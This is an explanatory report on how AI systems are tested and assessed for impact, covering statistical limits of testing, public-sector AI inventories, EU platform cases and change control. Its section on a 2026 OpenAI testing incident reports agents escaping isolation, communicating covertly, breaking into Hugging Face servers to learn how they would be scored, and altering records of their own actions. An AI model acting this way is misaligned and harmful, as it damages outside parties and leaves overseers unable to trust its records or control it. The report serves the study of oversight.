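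The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, and often they are not. Suppose a developer gets its 10,000 tests by writing 100 questions and rewording each one 100 times. If the model responds the same way to every rewording of a question, the developer has in effect run only 100 tests, and the bound rises to about 3%, or 300,000 failures a day.

The office can use the same formula. If caseworkers check 300 of the chatbot's summaries against the original letters and find no serious omission, up to 1% of summaries could still contain one. With 200,000 claims a year and one letter per claim, that is up to 2,000 letters a year. This bound is looser than the developer's. But the developer usually has to guess what people will ask, while the office can draw its 300 letters at random from its own post and so knows that the tests resemble the real work.

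### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer can get more out of a small number of tests by recording how close the model came to failing. A chatbot's answers to the same question vary, so a question it usually refuses might get a harmful answer once in a million attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), a team mostly at Anthropic, estimated this probability for each test question in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They then looked at how quickly the highest probabilities rose as they added questions, and extended the curve to larger numbers of questions.

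Suppose a developer tries 1,000 questions. The ten most effective each have at least a 1 in 10^6 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the single most effective has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, between the top 1% of questions and the top 0.1%. The method assumes that it will fall by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, to about 2.7 for 10,000 questions and 1.8 for 100,000. The most effective of 100,000 questions would therefore have about a 1 in 60 chance of getting a harmful answer, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the most effective question in the original test.

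In symbols, let Q(n) be the probability that only one question in n exceeds. The method then assumes that

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

and fits the constants C and k to the ten most effective test questions. The formula comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the size of rare floods.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 machine-written questions and several Claude models. From samples of 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast the highest probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they give false reassurance. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

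Some forecasts were very far off, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have been off by a typical factor of 3,000 or more. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average error in percentage points was less than 2.

The team also ran a smaller experiment, closer to real use, in which they collected full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They predicted whether the most effective question would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases. In another experiment, they varied the background instructions that tell a model what role to play, and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

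A harmful answer can become likely across many users even when no single question reliably produces one. If 100,000 people each ask a question with a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

All these forecasts assume that the test questions come from the same mix as the real ones. The simulated attackers did not learn from their failures, whereas real ones do. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by a factor of only about a thousand, because generating enough questions to check a larger forecast would cost too much. A developer who goes from 1,000 tests to a billion daily uses extrapolates by a factor of a million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) later tested this general approach over an even smaller factor. It reports reliable forecasts from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to the other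 70%, which is only 2.3 times as many.

Someone also has to specify the harmful behaviour in advance and have a way to recognise it. The method can therefore help measure the risk from a known danger, but it does not address dangers nobody has thought of.

### Test conditions and real use

A model does not always behave in use as it did in a test. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to their multiple-choice questions might not reflect how a model handles more open-ended requests. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers planning lessons use a model very differently from software developers. A good average over all tasks, even if accurate, could therefore hide poor results on the office's task of summarising claimants' letters.

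Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Anthropic says one limitation of its report is that this may happen more often than it believes.

Developers can distort results too. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's cars polluted more on the road than in official tests, though they don't accuse AI companies of anything similar. They argue that competition rewards quick releases and high scores on well-known benchmarks over a long-term understanding of risk.

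### A break-in during testing

In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit software flaws, the models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they broke into parts of the company's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

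Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for six days for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They report that about 1,200 agents (copies of a model working on their own tasks) had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how OpenAI's software would score their work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

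Hugging Face suffered this harm before any release. A report due when a model goes on sale would have come too late, and might never have been required for the model mainly responsible. California's summaries of internal risk come closer to covering this case, but a quarterly summary could have missed the whole episode because only about two months passed between the first unauthorised message and the break-in.

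OpenAI had its own warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, but Axios reports that the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. Another OpenAI system checks models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI later found that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

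The tests also ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have, because they were meant to show what the models could do. OpenAI later found that, in this kind of test, the usual ChatGPT settings could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An assessor who assumed the product would behave as the models did in the tests would therefore have greatly overestimated the danger to ordinary users, but would have needed to look beyond the product to see the danger to Hugging Face.

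The test had a flaw that someone could have looked for. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may have been impossible. The 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An agent that could not solve a task honestly had a reason to look for another way to pass it.

The incident also weakens the statistics. The agents pooled their discoveries, so their tests were not independent and the 3/n bound does not apply to the results. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had made small alterations to the records of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, so an auditor who trusted those records would sometimes have been wrong about what a model did.

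OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", paused some training and delayed the release of its Astra model. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever it tests or trains them with tools. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models also hacked real systems during tests. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Lawsuits and official investigations have followed, but a laboratory could act sooner by treating a test of a powerful model as a use that needs its own impact assessment beforehand.

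### What METR found at Anthropic

A developer's risk report can also mislead by what it leaves out. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. The threshold matters for assessment because, if each model helps to build the next one sooner, everyone has less time to study each one.

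In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR also read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

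Anthropic's public statement was literally true of that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader of the public version could easily have concluded that the models were not close to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

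METR went further in a second study, for which Anthropic gave it internal data and interviews with about 15 employees over 11 weeks. METR's staff did not ask for or get access to the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

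The benchmark evidence alone supports a wide range of estimates. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the factor varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The data on unreleased models added something that outsiders could not have worked out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out.

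In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The public report had put the company below a factor of two about three months earlier.

Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. This is a fair concern, since a faster race would leave less time for safety work everywhere. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged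 that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### When testing and review make a difference

Outside reviewers have nevertheless improved what companies publish. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that its evidence did not support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence had since appeared. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published its original review alongside an updated one so that readers could compare them.

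These reviews depend on the company's cooperation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a company with worse results could use such a veto, and the public might never learn of the review. METR can embarrass a developer but cannot stop a release, so it is not an accountability forum in the sense used here.

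Anthropic also publishes more than it has to. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because the company disclosed alarming details it could have withheld. His view depends on the company not silently leaving out the worst of them.

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example of tests changing a decision. In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release because the model was so much better at hacking than its predecessors. It instead gave access to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

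This was a favourable case for testing because the company only had to show that the model had a dangerous ability, which a few successful attacks can do. It did not have to show that a harmful behaviour was rare among billions of uses.

The restriction gave defenders about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic itself had chosen the original restriction. In April, the Commission could not yet fine a provider, and a less cautious company with the same test results could have put the model on sale.

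## Are required assessments carried out, and do they change decisions?

An organisation can fail a duty to assess by skipping the assessment, doing it badly, or doing it well and then ignoring the findings. Outsiders can sometimes spot a skipped assessment from a blank field in a public file. They need to know the system to spot a bad assessment, and they need to know what the organisation would otherwise have done to judge whether an assessment changed a decision. Journalists and researchers have therefore learned much more about whether organisations complete assessments than about whether the assessments do any good.

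### American agencies at the deadline

US federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact, the label that triggers an impact assessment. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 215 of the 445 belong to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Comparisons with 2024 vary. The first total for that year was 1,757, but BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* notes that several departments were missing from it. By January 2025 the total in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* had reached 2,133, which puts the growth at 69%. (OMB is the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office.)

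Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

| What agencies did | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reported the safeguards as complete | Veterans Affairs, for 90 high-impact systems in use |
| Paused or ended the use | Labor, for any system that fell short |
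| Retired the system or moved it back to an earlier stage | Veterans Affairs, for four systems |
| Decided that the system was not high-impact after all | Energy, for two Microsoft Copilot products; the Environmental Protection Agency, for a records system |
| Left some safeguards unfinished | NASA, independent review; State, appeals |
| Posted no update and did not reply | Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security |

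The best sign that the duty had some effect is that agencies stopped using some systems. But they may have stopped because of the threat of a shutdown, whatever the assessments contained. An agency's own statement that it has complied is also weak evidence. A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, while NASA's own inventory listed its monitoring plan as in progress and its independent review as incomplete.

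*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from OMB's file, shows that agencies reported a finished impact assessment for 37 of the 445 uses (8%). They described assessments for another 91 as in progress and gave no answer for the other 317 (71%).

The true number of finished assessments is probably higher, since some may have been done even where the entry is blank. The register also seems to lack some later updates, as Veterans Affairs alone filled in the safeguards for 90 systems. If all 90 have finished assessments and none is among the 37, the total rises to 127, or 29%. Systems that are not yet in use don't need a finished assessment.

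Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) made a fairer comparison by looking only at high-impact systems already in use. More than 85% of them lacked some of the required information about safeguards. That count included any system with even one missing answer, such as how to appeal, so it does not mean that 85% had no impact assessment. Neither figure is a compliance rate, but someone relying on the government's file could not find out whether agencies had assessed most of their high-impact systems.

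Agencies had also had more than a year to prepare. The Biden administration introduced similar duties in March 2024, and OMB then granted year-long extensions for 206 uses, BABL AI reports. According to the government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, impact assessments were among the safeguards for which agencies most often requested extra time. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that before the 2026 deadline, the FBI, whose high-impact uses include face recognition, still had not completed its required assessments.

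### Deciding that the duty does not apply

An agency can also avoid an assessment by concluding that its system is not high-impact, usually because the output is not a "principal basis" for a decision. OMB presumes that some kinds of use, including many in law enforcement, are high-impact, but an agency can overturn the presumption in writing. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies did so for 110 uses, which are not among the 445.

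Some of these decisions are surely right. An office assistant that drafts emails is seldom the main reason for a decision about anyone's rights. Brookings matched entries from the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found no wholesale relabelling. Of the uses that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept a strict label and 32 lost it. Eight other uses gained one. But the 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and for more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

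The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave this reason for ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department argued that ELITE's outputs were only standardised addresses, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). But an address can determine which home officers visit. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026), Froude calls it a fallacy to treat a tool as lower-risk because a human reviews its output. OMB gives her some support in the memorandum, where it wrote that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

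To apply the test properly, an agency has to know how much its staff rely on the AI. Suppose the welfare office from earlier sections calls its fraud score a mere aid to caseworkers. If caseworkers suspend payment in 95% of flagged cases and hardly ever in others, the score is in practice the main basis for the decision. The office could learn this from an impact assessment, but the American rule requires it to answer the question before it can decide whether to do one. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

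The exemptions have since become easier to use. In August 2026 the government's personnel agency advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*. In October, Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, reported that the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including bans on particular uses.

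### Homeland Security's late answers

Homeland Security missed the April deadline for updating its inventory, but its entries from January and July 2026 can be compared. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents began using an app called Mobile Fortify in May 2025. An agent photographs someone, and the app compares the image with government records to identify them. In January, ICE was still working on the impact assessment, which studies the harm the app might do to people, and had not set up a way to appeal, FedScoop reported. This was not necessarily a breach, because the April deadline had not yet passed.

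ICE had also begun to score job applicants with a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4 while it was still testing and assessing the tool.

FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares the two versions of the department's inventory. By July the department had filled in most of the missing safeguards for its high-impact uses. But Customs and Border Protection downgraded a system for checking travellers' identities without giving a reason, and erased its earlier answers about safeguards. ICE moved its licence plate reader back to pilot status, which exempts limited trials from most requirements, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025.

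The department upgraded one system, a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration, and described its safeguards. ICE retired the tool for job applicants and Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants were to abscond. An assessment may have exposed a problem with either tool, but readers of the inventory can only guess why ICE retired them. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that Hurricane Score had not helped ICE as intended.

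Homeland Security either had the safeguards in place by the April deadline and took three months to publish them, or kept using some systems without them.

All these comparisons leave out systems that an agency has not listed. Lawfare reports that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, according to records released after a lawsuit, but that only 23 appeared in the public inventory. In October 2026, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) accused DHS and ICE of still failing to meet even the current administration's minimal transparency standards.

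### Canada's published assessments

Canadian departments had published 22 algorithmic impact assessments by August 2024, according to Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*. The requirement had been in force for more than five years, so departments had published about four a year. Nearly half were for systems at the immigration department.

Calculating a compliance rate would require a count of the systems that the duty covers. Without that count, such a small number doesn't establish widespread non-compliance, because the record would be good if the duty covered 25 systems and very poor if it covered 200.

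Benoit Deshaies, who helped run the process, told Kaye that the quality of assessments had improved, though it still varied. IT departments wrote many of the early ones with little knowledge of law or human rights, and later teams had a broader mix of expertise. Deshaies had an interest in reporting improvement, but his account is a reason not to judge current assessments by complaints from the first few years. Departments don't have to work with his team, but he thought their assessments were more robust when they did.

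Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who has criticised these assessments, provides the best evidence that they help outsiders. He found that the immigration department had published an extra document with its assessment of a tool for sorting work permit applications. Lawyers had asked for such documents before, with little success. This one showed that an applicant's travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised the application. A lawyer with that information can ask better questions about a client's case, but its publication doesn't show that the department changed the tool.

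### Grok

Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, is a more serious test case because the harm was severe and easy to anticipate. The Digital Services Act required X to assess its risks every year and before launching any function with a critical impact.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined three of X's annual reports and found that none mentioned or assessed the chatbot Grok as a potential risk, although X had built it into the platform. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a "low risk item" on the grounds that X's controls were managing the risk.

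The low rating therefore seems to describe the risk X expected to remain after its safeguards had worked. Vergnolle also found that X took a narrow view of child protection, focusing on users' ages and children's access to the platform. This approach could easily miss a child who has never used X but appears in someone else's photograph.

In late 2025 and early 2026, users gave Grok photographs of real people, including children, and asked it to undress them or put them in sexual positions. Vergnolle, citing the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

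The European Commission opened an investigation into X on 26 January 2026, writing in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risks of adding Grok "seem to have materialised". It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced those risks, and whether X sent it a separate assessment before deploying functions with a critical impact. The public cannot tell from the annual reports whether X did so, because a separate assessment could exist that has not been published. X may have failed to write one, written a poor one, or ignored what it found.

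Vergnolle argues from company law that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, and that X had to include it in its assessment either way. Her argument is persuasive, but it is a scholar's reading of the law, not a ruling. She also mentions allegations that the Commission has not established: that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, that developers trained the model on child abuse material, and that it lacked standard guardrails.

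X published another assessment in 2026, after the scandal. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that X now acknowledged that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. But X discussed this mostly as a danger from images made elsewhere, even though the Commission was investigating images made by X's own chatbot.

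X was still under investigation at the start of December 2026, more than ten months after the Commission opened the case.

### Why TikTok gave way sooner

The Commission got a much faster result with TikTok Lite, a smaller version of the TikTok app. In April 2024 TikTok launched a scheme that let the app's users in France and Spain earn points toward rewards by watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction, particularly among children, before the launch. It opened a case on 22 April and threatened to suspend the scheme. TikTok suspended it two days later, and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU permanently.

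The duty to produce an assessment gave the Commission a quick reason to act against TikTok, though no assessment changed the company's decision. It is easier to establish that a company delivered no report before a launch than that its report was inadequate. The scheme was new, limited to two countries and separate from the main app, so TikTok could drop it with little loss. X would lose far more by removing Grok. TikTok settled the case, so the Commission never ruled on whether the company had broken the law.

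### Known risks, assessed every year

TikTok's main product has been harder to change. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that the company had not adequately assessed the risks of its "For You" feed. The feed selects videos similar to those a user has already watched, and can lead someone who lingers on a sad video into a long series about isolation or body image. The Commission calls this the "rabbit hole effect" in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. If the finding stands, TikTok will have carried out the assessment but done it badly.

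Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, comes closer to a case where assessment had no effect. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission wrote that Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements, but that this risk stayed largely the same through Meta's first four annual reports. The Commission thinks Meta failed to learn from experience, for example by not improving its detection of fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk.

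Scammers adapt to new safeguards, so a constant level of risk does not prove that Meta did nothing. The Commission also faults the assessment for not looking closely enough at tactics such as AI-generated videos in which a public figure appears to recommend an investment. Meta can still reply before the Commission decides, and if it loses, it could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

An outside auditor can find fault without changing the company's decision. In its 2026 assessment, Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that this would send people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir report that its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

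Regulators' guidance has changed what companies write in their reports. After the Commission published guidelines on protecting children in July 2025, most companies began to compare their measures with them. Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks. A longer list may lead to better safeguards, but Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports do not show whether the companies are keeping users safe.

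### A pilot in San José

In San José, California, an assessment and a public scandal both affected the same project, a combination that is rarely documented. In July 2023 the city council told staff to find out whether cameras could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city put cameras on a municipal vehicle, drove it around one district and let companies use the images to train software. The software learned to detect potholes and dumped rubbish, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in.

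The city's digital privacy office expected objections and worked with the research institute Data & Society on an impact assessment that involved local community groups. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, report that many residents feared the city would use the software to punish homeless people rather than help them find housing. Residents also wanted the city to make its purpose clear.

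The assessment was still under way in 2024 when The Guardian reported on the pilot on its front page. The article raised many of the same concerns and provoked an angry public response. The city then dropped the search for tents and lived-in vehicles and concentrated on road safety.

Young and Kneese conclude that the newspaper did more than the assessment to get the city to act. Their judgement carries some weight because they work for the institute that helped with the assessment, so they had reason to prefer the opposite conclusion. But nobody can know what the city would have done with the finished assessment without the article. The assessment may also have influenced what replaced the original plan, since residents had named road safety as a priority during the consultation.

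City staff said that an earlier or more public assessment could have answered some of the newspaper's concerns. That would have helped the city's reputation, but it would have helped the people living in the vehicles only if the city had also changed the pilot.

### Thirty-eight students

In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) tested whether filling in a form changes what assessors think. In March 2023 they randomly assigned 38 students from an AI ethics course to teams of three or four. Each student played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of users. The teams had one 80-minute class to assess an imaginary video chatbot, using a form from the Canadian government, the US government's council of chief information officers, or Microsoft. Half the teams assessed a chatbot that interviewed job applicants, and the rest assessed one that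 could do whatever a user wanted.

Before and after the exercise, students chose which of seven values, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. Half changed their choice. The students' average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and their average excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. Several also thought of harms, such as lost jobs, that no student had listed beforehand.

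Of the 19 students whose level of concern changed, 15 became more concerned. If each student had been equally likely to become more or less concerned, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. This calculation assumes the students changed their minds independently, but they had just spent the class talking to their teammates. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests because they regarded the study as preliminary.

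A bigger problem is that every student filled in a form. Students who had only discussed the chatbot for an hour might have become just as worried, so the discussion, rather than the form, could have caused the rise in concern.

The differences between forms are better evidence. Five students who used the Microsoft form, which has a specific question about stereotyping, listed it as a main concern afterwards, and no student with another form did. Several students who used the American form worried about children, and theirs was the only form with a question about them. The numbers are small, but they suggest that assessors notice the harms a form mentions and may more easily overlook those it omits.

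The students also found weaknesses that would matter in a workplace. They often did not know enough about the product to answer the questions, and the forms worked less well for the chatbot with no fixed purpose. One student noticed that the Canadian form gave credit for having a procedure without specifying what it should involve.

None of the assessors in the trial had a launch date, a budget or a manager who wanted the product released. The trial therefore offers some evidence of what assessors notice, but not of whether their employers will listen to them. Johnson and Heidari cite another project in which researchers and ten European AI companies designed a new form together. It involved real businesses, but companies that volunteer to design a form may be more willing to act on it than companies that are required to fill one in.

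### What a causal test would need

Researchers cannot measure the effect of assessments just by comparing assessed systems with unassessed ones. Agencies are supposed to assess the riskiest systems, which would probably cause more harm than the others even if the assessments worked.

When a government introduces a new assessment requirement, it could make a fairer comparison by drawing lots to decide which offices start this year and which start next year. Every office would first submit its plans, including the intended safeguards and launch date. A year later, people who did not know which group an office was in would record how far it had departed from those plans. They would also measure harm, for example by counting honest claimants who had lost payments, because an office can change a system without making it safer.

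Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose offices substantially change 10% of projects without an assessment and 25% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 100 projects in each group. If assessments raised the share only to 15%, they would need about 690 in each. The 445 high-impact uses in the United States would be enough to detect the larger difference but not the smaller, and Canada's 22 assessments would be too few for either. Randomly assigning whole offices instead of individual projects would require even more projects.

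If a government is unwilling to delay the duty for anyone, it could still choose at random which assessments get an outside reviewer. This would test the effect of the outside review, but not of the assessment as a whole.

Once there are enough assessments, researchers could also compare systems that score just below Canada's threshold for stricter safeguards with those just above it. Systems with 49% and 51% of the risk points should be much alike, so any large difference in outcomes would probably come from the safeguards. But the comparison would fail if departments adjusted their answers to stay below the threshold. One of the students who used the Canadian form wanted to be able to go back and see which answers would have lowered the score.

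## Can an assessment be kept up to date as the system changes?

In *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge advised people who must make decisions without knowing the consequences to prefer options whose mistakes can be detected early, do little damage in the meantime and cost little to correct. An assessor who follows this advice spends less effort on predicting every harm and more on working out how the operator will detect harms and respond to them.

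Detecting and reversing a harmful update quickly can protect many people, even if no one predicted the harm. Suppose an update to the welfare office's fraud software makes the office suspend payments to 20 more honest claimants each week. If the office takes six months to notice, and another three to return to its old checks because it has let half its investigators go, about 780 people lose payments. If it notices in six weeks and restores the previous version a week later, 140 do.

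Keeping a decision reversible costs money, because the office has to keep paying investigators it may not need, and the provider may charge more for a one-year contract than for a five-year one. A decision the office can easily reverse may also have permanent effects on someone else. For example, the office can restart a suspended payment in a day, but that won't get a tenant back the flat she lost in the meantime.

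### Changes that count as substantial

The EU AI Act requires a provider to repeat its conformity assessment, the check against the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Anyone else who makes such a change becomes the system's provider and takes on the duties of that role.

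CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, applies the definition to a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department later uses it to pick employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification. It is much harder to say whether a change is substantial when the department only retrains the software on the past year's applications, or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist in the vendor's settings menu. Lowering the cut-off affects who gets an interview without changing the code or training data.

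The vendor, like the provider of the welfare office's chatbot, might also replace the general-purpose model underneath the software. According to CERRE, whether this counts as a substantial change depends on what the provider planned for. Under Article 43(4), when a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial.

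This allowance is sensible for systems that learn continuously, but it gives the provider a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. "Periodic retraining to maintain performance" would cover almost anything. "Quarterly retraining on the same 40 types of data, as long as no more than 35% of flagged claims in any district turn out to be honest" would let an inspector tell whether an update was covered.

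The Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this in June 2026. CERRE suggests that the guidelines give examples of changes that count and changes that don't, as European guidance on medical software already does, and that they cover changes to safeguards and human oversight as well as to the model.

Examples would help with single systems, but less with linked ones. CERRE imagines a hospital where one company's system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second system uses that estimate to advise on the anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. Under a plan it declared in advance, the first company then retrains its system on more recent patients, and the estimates become more accurate for elderly people. The makers of the other two systems tested them with the old estimates, so the ward alarm may get worse even though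 nobody has changed it and no company has made a substantial modification.

General-purpose chatbots raise a different problem. A provider that sells one as an office assistant has not carried out a conformity assessment, so there is no baseline for judging later versions. Personnel staff might use the chatbot to summarise CVs and then to compare candidates, and CERRE finds it unclear at what point their employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. A low threshold would put heavy duties on a huge number of ordinary offices, while a high one would miss uses such as a caseworker asking a chatbot whether a claimant sounds truthful.

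The biggest gap for the welfare office is that this trigger applies to the provider's conformity assessment, not to the office's own impact assessment. The office has to learn about the change from someone and then decide for itself whether to update its assessment. A provider also has a reason to call its changes minor, particularly if its system was in use before the Act's start date and would come under the Act only after a significant change in design.

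### Approving changes before anyone makes them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has gone furthest in dealing with changes ahead of time. A manufacturer that alters a device generally has to apply to the FDA again, and *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) reports that approval can take more than a year for some AI devices. The FDA proposed an alternative in 2019, which Congress authorised in 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a manufacturer can now include a "predetermined change control plan" in its first application, so that the application covers later changes as well as the device itself.

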